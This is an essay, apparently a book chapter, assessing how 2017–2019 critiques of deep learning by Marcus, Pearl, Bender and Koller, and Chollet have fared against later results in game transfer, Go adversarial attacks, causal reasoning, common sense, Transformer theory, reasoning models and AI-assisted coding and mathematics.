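DeepMind next varied the game itself. In 2021 it introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a computer generates the terrain, the objects and every player's goals. A goal might be to hold a purple ball or to stay out of another player's sight. Each agent in the last generation trained on about 3.4 million tasks from some 700,000 different games.

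DeepMind then tested these agents on games they had not seen in training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. They earned at least some reward in almost every test where that was possible. Earning some reward is a weak standard, but the Breakout agent had struggled even when its paddle was moved a few pixels.

A second version, in 2023, hid some of the rules. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touched, and the agent had to discover this by experimenting over several attempts. Its weights did not change during the test, so it adapted much as a language model learns from its prompt. It improved about as quickly as people who tried the same tasks. Larger networks and more training tasks both helped, as they had in Procgen. But all the tasks shared one simulated world with the same physics and controls, so the agent's skills were of little use outside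 it.

Training on many different tasks does not guarantee that an agent will learn new ones more easily, as DeepMind's Gato showed in 2022. Gato was a single network with 1.2 billion weights that could play Atari games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. It had learned 604 tasks by imitating recorded examples, mostly from specialised agents. The researchers held back a few other tasks, then gave Gato a small number of examples of each. Its earlier training helped with some of these tasks, but not with Boxing, the only Atari game among them.

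### Games that a model has read about

SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, brings in knowledge from outside games by combining training on commercial video games with Gemini, Google's large language model. It looks at the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person does. When a user told it to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it went to the red one. It could also follow instructions in games it had not trained on, such as the Viking survival game *ASKA*, and did better there than its predecessor. DeepMind acknowledged that it still had trouble with long, multi-step tasks.

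General language models can now finish some long games without special training. An early success came in May 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue*, a role-playing game that takes most people around 30 hours. An older Anthropic model had failed to leave the house where the story begins. Gemini had help from an independent engineer's program, which converted information from the game's memory into text. Gemini's first run took 813 hours, and a later one took about half as long.

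Pokémon is a poor test of adapting to a new game because the internet is full of guides to it. Gemini clearly drew on them, and they sometimes misled it. For example, it spent hours looking for a cup of tea that players need in a later remake but that isn't in the original. Using knowledge gained from reading is a real form of transfer, and people do it too, but it doesn't show how a model would handle a game nobody has written about. ARC-AGI-3, a set of invented games without instructions, tests that more directly.

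### The ring that Go programs miss

Go programs had seemed the least likely to have such gaps, since they play millions of games against an opponent that keeps improving. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker solely to beat KataGo, using about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it won 97 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million steps for every move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

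In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker draws KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and gradually surrounds it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often doesn't detect the danger until one move before it loses the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method from the attacker's games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help, and won even after giving it a head start of nine stones. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other leading programs with the same weakness.

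In ordinary play, KataGo remains stronger than any human player. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong report, describes a match that July in which Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. However, Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours on the clock, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

The weakness has been hard to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three attempts:

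- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its practice games. The original attack stopped working, but a retrained attacker won 56 per cent of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched through 65,536 steps a move.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The last attacker still won 42 per cent of games at the same depth of search. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute, won 81 per cent when KataGo searched less.
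- They built a Go program from a Transformer, in case convolution was to blame. It lost to the same kind of attack.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against a copy of itself encounters a huge number of positions but a single style of opponent, as the laser-tag agents did. That would fit the simpler explanation for the failures in this field, that agents train in too few environments. The evidence from laser tag, CoinRun and XLand strongly supports this explanation, because agents became more general when researchers added variety without changing the basic method.

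Go is harder to explain in this way. Over nine rounds, KataGo learned to handle each form of the ring it met but remained vulnerable to the next. The differences between these forms look slight to a person, and a beginner who understands one ring can deal with the others. More variety might eventually be enough, but KataGo was learning a much narrower lesson from each example than a person would. This is a real defect, but it isn't limited to reinforcement learning, since image networks trained on labelled pictures also remain vulnerable to new attacks after learning to resist old ones.

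### Marcus's shooting-game test

Marcus's 2018 challenge was for a system to learn one first-person shooting game and use what it learned to do better at another. DeepMind had partial success within a single such game, *Quake III Arena*. It trained a varied population of agents to play capture the flag on computer-generated maps. In 2019 it reported that they could beat strong human players on new maps and cooperate with human teammates they had never met.

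Evidence of transfer between different games came later. In 2024, DeepMind tested the first version of SIMA on nine three-dimensional games. On average, an agent trained on all but one of the games did nearly as well on the remaining game as an agent trained on that game alone. The tasks were simple, such as turning left or climbing a ladder, and most took about ten seconds.

NitroGen, an agent that Nvidia and several universities released in December 2025, comes closer to Marcus's comparison. It learned from 40,000 hours of recorded play in more than 1,000 games. The researchers then gave NitroGen and an untrained network of the same design the same small amount of training on a game that NitroGen had not seen. NitroGen succeeded at up to 52 per cent more tasks than the other network. Marcus had proposed a test with a pair of shooters, so this was not exactly his test, but experience of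 some games clearly helped with another. Both SIMA and NitroGen learned mainly by imitating human players, an advantage that the Breakout agent did not have.

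## Could systems trained on correlations handle causes and common sense?

A game-playing agent can press a button and see what happens, but most deep learning systems of 2018 learned from records that people had collected. Marcus's seventh concern was that such records show correlations rather than causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) made a mathematical argument for this concern the same month.

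### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorted questions into three levels:

- **Association**, written P(y | x), is about how likely y is when we observe x. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss.
- **Intervention**, written P(y | do(x)), is about how likely y would be if somebody made x happen. A shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price can't simply look up past sales, because it may have raised prices before for reasons that also affected demand.
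- **Counterfactuals** are about what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. One example is whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

He argued that information from one level is not enough to answer questions at a higher one. He put deep learning at the bottom, "side by side with textbook curve-fitting exercises", and thought that neither more data nor a different training objective would move it up. In his view, human-level AI could not come from "model-blind learning machines" alone.

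To see the difference between the first two levels, suppose 1,000 people have a disease, half of them severely, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Severe cases recovered | Mild cases recovered | All recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 160 of 400 (40%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Did not take it | 30 of 100 (30%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

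P(recovery | drug) is 50 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for people who didn't take the drug. A network that predicts recovery from these records would be right to treat the drug as a bad sign. But the drug helps both groups. To find out what would happen if everyone took it, we have to weight the two recovery rates by each group's share of all the patients:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65

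The same calculation gives 0.55 if nobody takes it, so the drug raises the recovery rate by ten points.

This calculation relies on knowing that severity influenced who got the drug. Suppose instead that doctors had given the drug to a random half of the patients, and that researchers recorded severity a week later. The drug might then have made the illness severe. The table could look the same, but the right comparison would now be between 50 and 70 per cent, which would show that the drug was harmful. Researchers could not tell these two cases apart by collecting more records of the same kind.

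*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proved that this problem is general. For any system of causes and effects, another system would produce the same observations but respond differently to some intervention. Experiments almost never settle all counterfactual questions either. Suppose that in a trial, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients survive. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save those who would have died and kill those who would have lived. A treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without the treatment in the second.

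This result, the causal hierarchy theorem, is about what data can establish, so it applies to human scientists as much as to neural networks. A learner can still draw causal conclusions if it starts with some assumptions about causes or can get data from experiments. Bareinboim and colleagues placed reinforcement learning at the second level, because an agent acts and sees the results. Pearl was therefore right about systems that have only passive observations and no causal assumptions. The weak point in his case against deep learning was the premise that its data would always be passive observations.

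### Learning from other people's experiments

Unlike most data, text includes people's accounts of what they did and what happened next. A report of a drug trial, for example, describes an intervention even to readers who took no part in it. Pearl similarly said in a 2023 interview that language models learn from texts by people who already have causal models of the world.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested how far this kind of learning can go. They trained an agent to imitate an expert in a simulated system of five variables, A to E. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. The causal links varied between episodes, but in training D never influenced E, even indirectly.

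In the test, D was the strongest influence on E. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simple rules based on correlations. The agent had therefore learned from recorded examples alone how to find causes, though it had to experiment during the test to find them.

The researchers also gave a language model with 70 billion weights four worked examples of a puzzle. The model had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. It could handle a puzzle whose answer was a feature that had never been correct in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues cautioned that their systems were small and simple, and that learning by acting is often more effective.

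In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues accepted that text offers a "loop hole" in the theorem but drew a more pessimistic conclusion. A person can learn that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many places, or by reading it on Wikipedia. They conjectured that a language model gives a correct causal answer only when it has seen the relevant causal fact in its training text, and admitted that parts of this would be extremely hard to check. The experiments with agents show that passive training can teach more than a list of facts, but they don't refute the conjecture, because those agents were not language models.

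### Reciting causes or working them out

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues published the best-known favourable results in 2023. They named two quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and asked GPT-4 which caused the other. It was right 97 per cent of the time, 13 points better than the best earlier methods, which worked from measurements. This ability is useful, but a model could answer such questions entirely from what it had read. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Bauer and colleagues thought that the models of the time could answer questions from existing causal knowledge but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily.

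Zečević and colleagues asked questions that relied less on memory, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45 per cent right, when always answering yes would have scored 75 per cent. GPT-4 got them all right. On questions about everyday physics, such as what happens when a ball rolls off a table, GPT-3 scored 61 per cent and GPT-4 scored 92 per cent. The researchers warned that GPT-4 might have seen both sets of questions in training. But it also got 13 of 15 right on a newer set, and all 15 when its prompt included worked examples. Some of the newer questions used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 can't have memorised facts about these, though it may have learned the general pattern of the argument.

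A harder test, Corr2Cause, describes correlations between unnamed variables and asks whether a causal claim follows. For example, if A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, then under standard assumptions A and B must both be causes of C. Models trained specifically for this test did well until the questions were reworded, when one model's score fell from 95 to 55.

In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested reasoning models without special training. They reported F1, a score out of 100 that is lowered by both false alarms and missed cases. Guessing scored 20, GPT-4 scored 29 and the small reasoning model o3-mini scored 66. When they split the work into four stages, o3-mini reached 84. The stages came from a standard algorithm for finding causes, so the model was following a method that people had supplied.

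High scores can also be misleading. Recent reasoning models often get more than 90 per cent on CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) showed that a simple classifier could get 87 per cent using only surface features of the questions. For many questions about a treatment's effect, comparing the first two probabilities in the text nearly always gave the right answer, although that rule fails in the drug example above.

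They then deleted the description of which variables influence which, information that a correct calculation needs. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. On CounterBench, a newer test with similar questions, models that had done well on CLadder did no better than guessing. Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models learned CLadder's patterns from copies in their training data. They can't prove this without access to that data, but the CLadder scores are clearly poor evidence of causal reasoning.

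Counterfactuals remained difficult even in computer code, where recent models are strong. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested models on programs with a hidden value. A model had to infer that value from what the program had done, then predict what the program would have done with a different input. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect when given the hidden value, but scored less than half when they had to infer it. Newer models have improved on causal problems. GPT-6 ranks well above GPT-5.5 on *CausalDS* (2026), a test for agents that analyse data.

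The most direct test of Pearl's concern is whether a model can discover causes that nobody has written about. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on simulated systems whose variables had meaningless names. Each model had a limited budget for collecting observations or running experiments to find out which variables directly affected an outcome.

A mid-range model found the right structure in 14 of 15 cases when the researchers gave it data from well-controlled experiments, and in nine when the same amount of data came from poorly controlled ones. Models that had to plan their own experiments did much worse. In the simpler of two settings, 94 per cent of the errors that Liu and colleagues could trace came from experimental design. A budget 125 times larger raised the success rate from 17 to 78 per cent, mainly because the models tested more variables.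 Even then, only 15 per cent of runs included an experiment that held the other variables fixed.

Language models can therefore answer questions at all three of Pearl's levels, and can often draw the right conclusion from good experimental data. They are much less reliable at deciding which experiment to run, even though their training text must contain a great many descriptions of how scientists decide this.

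### Salads, carrots and suitcases

Much of common sense is causal knowledge that people rarely state. In 2018, Marcus gave three examples of questions that anyone can answer without special training: whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to use deep learning to answer such questions. He also wrote that no training set would tell us how best to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes.

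Current chatbots answer all of these questions easily. A training set did help once it included a large part of the internet. Marcus had been thinking of networks that sort inputs into categories, and his claim was reasonable for those. But he called for "entirely different sorts of tools" alongside deep learning, and the tool that succeeded was a much larger neural network trained to predict text.

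Researchers already had a more systematic test, proposed in 2011 by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. It uses pairs of sentences, now called Winograd schemas, in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, so Levesque expected a program to need knowledge of trophies and suitcases. At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58 per cent right, not far above guessing.

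Language models made the problem much easier. A program replaces the pronoun with each candidate and uses the model to calculate which version of the sentence is more probable. In 2019, GPT-2 got 71 per cent of a standard set of 273 sentences right this way. Later that year, a pretrained model reached 90 per cent after further training on WinoGrande, a new collection of about 44,000 similar problems.

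WinoGrande suggested that word associations might have given away some of the original answers, as they had in earlier language tests. Its new collection filtered out such problems, and the best models scored up to 79 per cent on it, while people scored 94 per cent. GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent in 2023. Winograd schemas no longer separate machines from people as Levesque had hoped, but they turned out to require less common sense than he thought.

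### The frogs and the grape juice

In January 2020, Marcus published informal tests in which he wrote the start of a passage and had GPT-2 continue it. When he wrote that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 wrote that there were seventeen frogs. When he wrote that he had left his clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, it wrote that they were at his mother's house. He concluded that predicting words was no substitute for keeping track of what was happening in the world.

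That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tried the same approach on GPT-3. In one prompt, a thirsty person accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a bad cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." They judged that it had little understanding of what its words meant.

Some of these failures reflect the prompts as much as the model. GPT-3 was trained to continue documents, and a story that mentions an odd ingredient and a blocked nose may well be about poison. But the answer of seventeen frogs has no similar explanation, and Marcus and Davis were right that neither model was reliable about everyday situations.

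Current models handle the passages about frogs, dry cleaning and juice correctly. That alone is weak evidence, because the passages have been on the internet for years, but the models also handle new versions with different objects and numbers. The criticism was right about what GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do, but wrong as evidence that larger models trained on text would keep making such mistakes.

Changing a familiar question is a better test than repeating it, because a model can get the original right for the wrong reason. Zečević and colleagues asked several models the old riddle of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, and all except GPT-4 chose the metal. Early versions of ChatGPT could answer the riddle, but they often still said that both weigh the same when the question compared two kilograms of feathers with one of steel.

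### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a different kind of claim in 2020. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the people.

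Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to convey, usually about something outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus learns to imitate the messages two people send each other through an underwater cable, then takes the place of one of them. It can manage small talk. But when the other person reports being attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

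The story contains a prediction about behaviour as well as a claim about meaning. The prediction has fared badly for large language models, which can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. But the models have an advantage over the octopus, because they learned from internet text that includes plenty of advice about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from.

Test scores can neither refute nor confirm the claim about meaning. If meaning requires a connection to the world, a system could in principle answer every question correctly without one. Wrong answers don't prove a lack of understanding, since a person can understand a question and still get it wrong. To settle the matter, people would first have to agree on what counts as a connection. One might say that text written by people who have seen bears provides one, or that the system would have to see a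 bear itself.

Lampinen and colleagues treated the octopus thought experiment as an argument about causal structure hidden in language, which makes part of it testable. If a system can use what it has read to run a new experiment and then act successfully on the result, it has learned something about the world as well as about words. Bender and Koller could still say that the system doesn't understand, but an engineer could no longer use that claim to predict what it will fail to do. Bender and Koller's argument also covers only systems trained on text, and many leading models now learn from images too.

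## Could neural networks learn to program and to reason in many steps?

It is easier to check whether a program works than whether a system understands bears. Chollet made programming his first example of what deep learning could not do. In his 2017 post on the Keras blog, he imagined a dataset of hundreds of thousands or even millions of product descriptions, each paired with the source code that engineers had written to match it. Even with that data, he wrote, nobody could train a network to read a new description and produce the codebase. He thought deep learning was also incapable of applying the scientific method, long-term planning and "algorithmic-like data manipulation".

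His main reason was that a network computes a smooth function, and most programs don't behave like one. But a smooth function can match a program exactly when the program's inputs are discrete. For example, suppose a program outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary digits is 1, and 0 otherwise. The smooth function x + y − 2xy gives the right answer in all four cases. Its value at x = 0.5 doesn't matter, because the program never receives that input. Text and code are discrete too, and for any finite table of inputs and outputs there is a smooth function that matches every row.

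With 100 binary digits, however, the table has about 10^30 rows, too many for a network to store one by one. Chollet allowed for this, writing that a task might have no network of practical size, or that training might not find one. These are the stronger parts of his argument, and they don't depend on smoothness.

They apply less to sorting than he suggested. A network can sort a list of different numbers by comparing every pair and counting how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. It can do all the counting at once, so it needs only a few layers.

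### How much fits in one pass

Tasks whose steps depend on one another are harder. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3) and passes its input through each of them once before producing a token.

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the third. Someone swaps the cups in places 3 and 5, then 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 2 and 4. A model that writes down the ball's place after each swap produces 5, 5, 2, 4. Each place depends only on the previous place and the current swap, so the model can work it out in one pass, however long the list of swaps is.

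A model that has to answer at once must process the whole list in a single pass. It could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take 10 rounds, and a million would take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but the number of layers is fixed, so this method fails when the list is long enough.

In practice, that limit is far off for the cups. If each round took three layers, 96 layers could in principle handle about four billion swaps. But the network would have to learn the method during training, and for some other problems nobody knows how to do the steps in parallel.

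*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave an early proof of such limits. One of the tasks was parity, deciding whether a string of binary digits contains an even number of 1s. Hahn first considered a simplified Transformer in which each attention unit attends only to the position with the highest score. Setting a small share of the digits to chosen values can draw all the attention to them, so that the output depends on only a few of the rest. Changing an ignored digit changes the right answer but not the output, so a network of fixed size must fail on long enough strings.

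Hahn's result is weaker for real Transformers, which average over many positions. One digit among thousands barely changes an average, so the network's predictions become less confident as the string grows. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a Transformer that computes parity perfectly, and used layer normalisation, a standard component, to restore its confidence. A Transformer can therefore compute parity in one pass, though nobody had shown that ordinary training would find their solution.

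Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains by writing intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. The gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n:

| Steps written | What a Transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
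| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the cups |
| About n² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Each token a model writes becomes part of its next input, so the model can use its own output as memory. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a Transformer can simulate one step of a simple computer with each token it writes.

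Making the network wider is a poor substitute for adding layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a network would become more powerful if its number of layers grew only with the logarithm of the input length, while its width would probably have to grow intractably fast for the same effect. In experiments reported in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Transformers without written steps needed many layers to solve inherently serial tasks, or could not solve them at all.

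Several of these results rest on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) adds that small choices in the mathematical model, such as the precision of the numbers, can greatly change what it can compute. Still, the theory supports part of Chollet's argument, because a single pass through a fixed network does too little computation for many programs. It also suggests a remedy that needs no new kind of network.

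### From Codex to reasoning models

In 2021, OpenAI trained Codex, a version of GPT-3 with 12 billion weights, on public code from the website GitHub. The researchers, led by Mark Chen, wrote 164 small programming problems and ran each answer to see whether it worked. GPT-3 solved none of them. Codex solved 28.8 per cent at the first attempt, and about 70 per cent when allowed 100 attempts at each problem.

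These were single functions of a few lines, much smaller than a codebase. Codex also had trouble with descriptions that chained simple operations, such as converting a string to lower case and then removing every third character. Each extra operation cut its success rate by a factor of two or three. Even so, it had learned from examples to turn English into working code, four years after Chollet wrote that no amount of data would be enough to learn to generate a whole codebase from a description.

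The next advance came from changing the prompt. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave language models eight example arithmetic problems with the working written out. The largest model, with 540 billion weights, then solved 57 per cent of a set of school problems, while the same model with the same weights solved 18 per cent when the examples gave only the answers. Models with fewer than about 100 billion weights gained little, because their working was fluent but wrong.

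OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained specifically to produce long working of this kind. OpenAI gave few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method when it released R1 in January 2025. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts. A program checks each final answer, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward r. The training then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

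advantage = (r − average r of the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

Suppose four of 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

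In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a model without showing it how to reason. Its score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check and revise its own work.

It isn't clear how much of this ability was new. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, allowing both the same total amount of text and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The two kinds did about equally well on an older set of mathematics problems, so the training may partly have made existing skills more reliable. The reasoning models did better on newer and harder problems.

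### The Tower of Hanoi

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple then ran a more contentious experiment, using problems whose difficulty they could increase without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg to help. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

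The researchers tested several reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on this and three other puzzles. Accuracy fell almost to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models started to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that such models might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

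Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by an AI model, Claude Opus, made three main objections:

- In one puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river in a boat for three. With six or more pairs this is impossible, but the test counted the models' failure to do it against them.
- Long solutions could exceed the permitted output, and some models had said they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long.
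- When asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen admitted to having run too few trials for firm statistics.

The first objection was right, and Apple's researchers later dropped the impossible cases. The second explains less, because at about ten tokens a move, the solution for eight disks takes 2,550 tokens, well under the limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues also replied that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40.

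Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results did not fully support either side. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer was no longer a problem, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. On river crossings that had a solution, it solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which leaves very few safe moves.

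A small, constant error rate can explain much of the collapse. If a model makes each move correctly 99 per cent of the time, it completes 31 moves in 73 per cent of attempts but 255 moves in only 8 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, it completes 255 moves in 77 per cent of attempts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that modest gains on single steps allow much longer tasks, and that models fail long tasks because they make mistakes in carrying out a plan. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also attributes such failures to small errors that build up. The arithmetic is simplified, because accuracy on each step also tends to fall as a task goes on.

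Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, removed the errors instead. They used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, and gave every move to a fresh copy of a fairly small model. Copies voted on each move until one answer was ahead by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is one rival answer, the vote chooses correctly with probability

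1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, it goes wrong about once in 100 million moves, so a run of a million has about a 99 per cent chance of being perfect. Their system completed all the moves without a mistake. But people had divided the task into steps, so the experiment showed reliable execution but not planning.

Apple's researchers defended their decision not to let the models run code by asking how a model that could not reliably carry out steps on its own could be expected to "write complex code". Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) answer this question in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, where models had to reconstruct a long random formula one term at a time. At each step, a model received the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and had to pick the next term from 220 possibilities. This required removing the effect of all the earlier terms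 from every row, so the work grew with the formula although the method stayed the same.

With 15 earlier terms and no tools, the frontier models Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 were right ten and six times out of ten, respectively. With 127 terms, each was right three times in 100. When they could write and run code, Sol was right 50 times out of 50 and Opus 49. In another test, a smaller model kept a program that had just worked but could no longer run it, and it did no better than guessing. A model can therefore write a correct procedure that it can't carry out itself, just as people can write programs for calculations they couldn't do by hand.

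### Codebases and theorems

Programming is now among the most common uses of these models. Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Europa Press also reported this figure in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of its value, and engineers still direct and review the work.

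Evidence about whole tasks is closer to what Chollet had in mind. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Leading" meant completing most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision, which takes planning as well as coding.

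The best models still fail at many programming tasks. The highest score on FrontierCode 2.0, a difficult coding test, is about half of the maximum.

The results in mathematics are more surprising. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some setting of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them, such as "A or not B or C". Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts for n variables. The faster methods researchers had found still took exponential time, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT must. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it. The exponent in the new algorithm's running time becomes a vanishingly small fraction of n as n grows. An internal Claude model discovered the result, and the proof has been checked by computer.

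A day earlier, OpenAI had announced its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) by an AI model. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting of the variables unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, so it saves no work on any problem that fits in a computer. But the hypothesis was about problems that grow without limit. Most experts had believed it, so the models can't have copied the refutation from their training text.

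According to Anthropic, another research version of Claude found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. An employee who was not a mathematician had asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. Its first 650 ideas failed. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of programs, partly to check ideas against known values. Testing ideas and discarding the ones that fail is a large part of the scientific method, at least in fields where a computer can run the tests.

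### Were these the networks Chollet described?

Chollet was wrong that neural networks could not learn to program, however much data they had. His claims about long-term planning and scientific reasoning were also wrong as general claims, although models remain unreliable at both. His claim about algorithm-like data manipulation has held up best. In Koplow and colleagues' experiment, even the strongest models could not continue a simple calculation for long without tools.

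In one sense, the successful systems are the kind he described. They are many-layered networks trained by gradient descent, and nobody built variables or rules of logic into them. His second Keras post had extended the analysis to every kind of training, so his failed prediction wasn't limited to networks trained on labelled examples.

But his argument was about a single smooth mapping from input to output, and these systems apply such a mapping in a loop. He had thought looping added little to recurrent networks, partly because they carry information between steps as points in a continuous space. A language model carries it as words and symbols, and choosing each token is a discrete step, so the whole process is no longer smooth. A model that can run code also gains much of what he had wanted to add to networks, such as loops and long-term memory.

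He also correctly expected interest in programs that write programs to revive. He thought generating networks with such operations inside them would be "far more tractable and useful than directly generating source code". Language models instead succeeded by generating source code directly. They learned from examples on the internet, and engineers had already built interpreters to run the code.

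## What did Chollet's ARC puzzles show about adapting to novelty?

Language models had millions of programs to learn from, so their success at programming doesn't show how well they handle a task with only a few examples. The puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) offer a way to test this. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he designed the puzzles to measure it.

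### How to buy a high score

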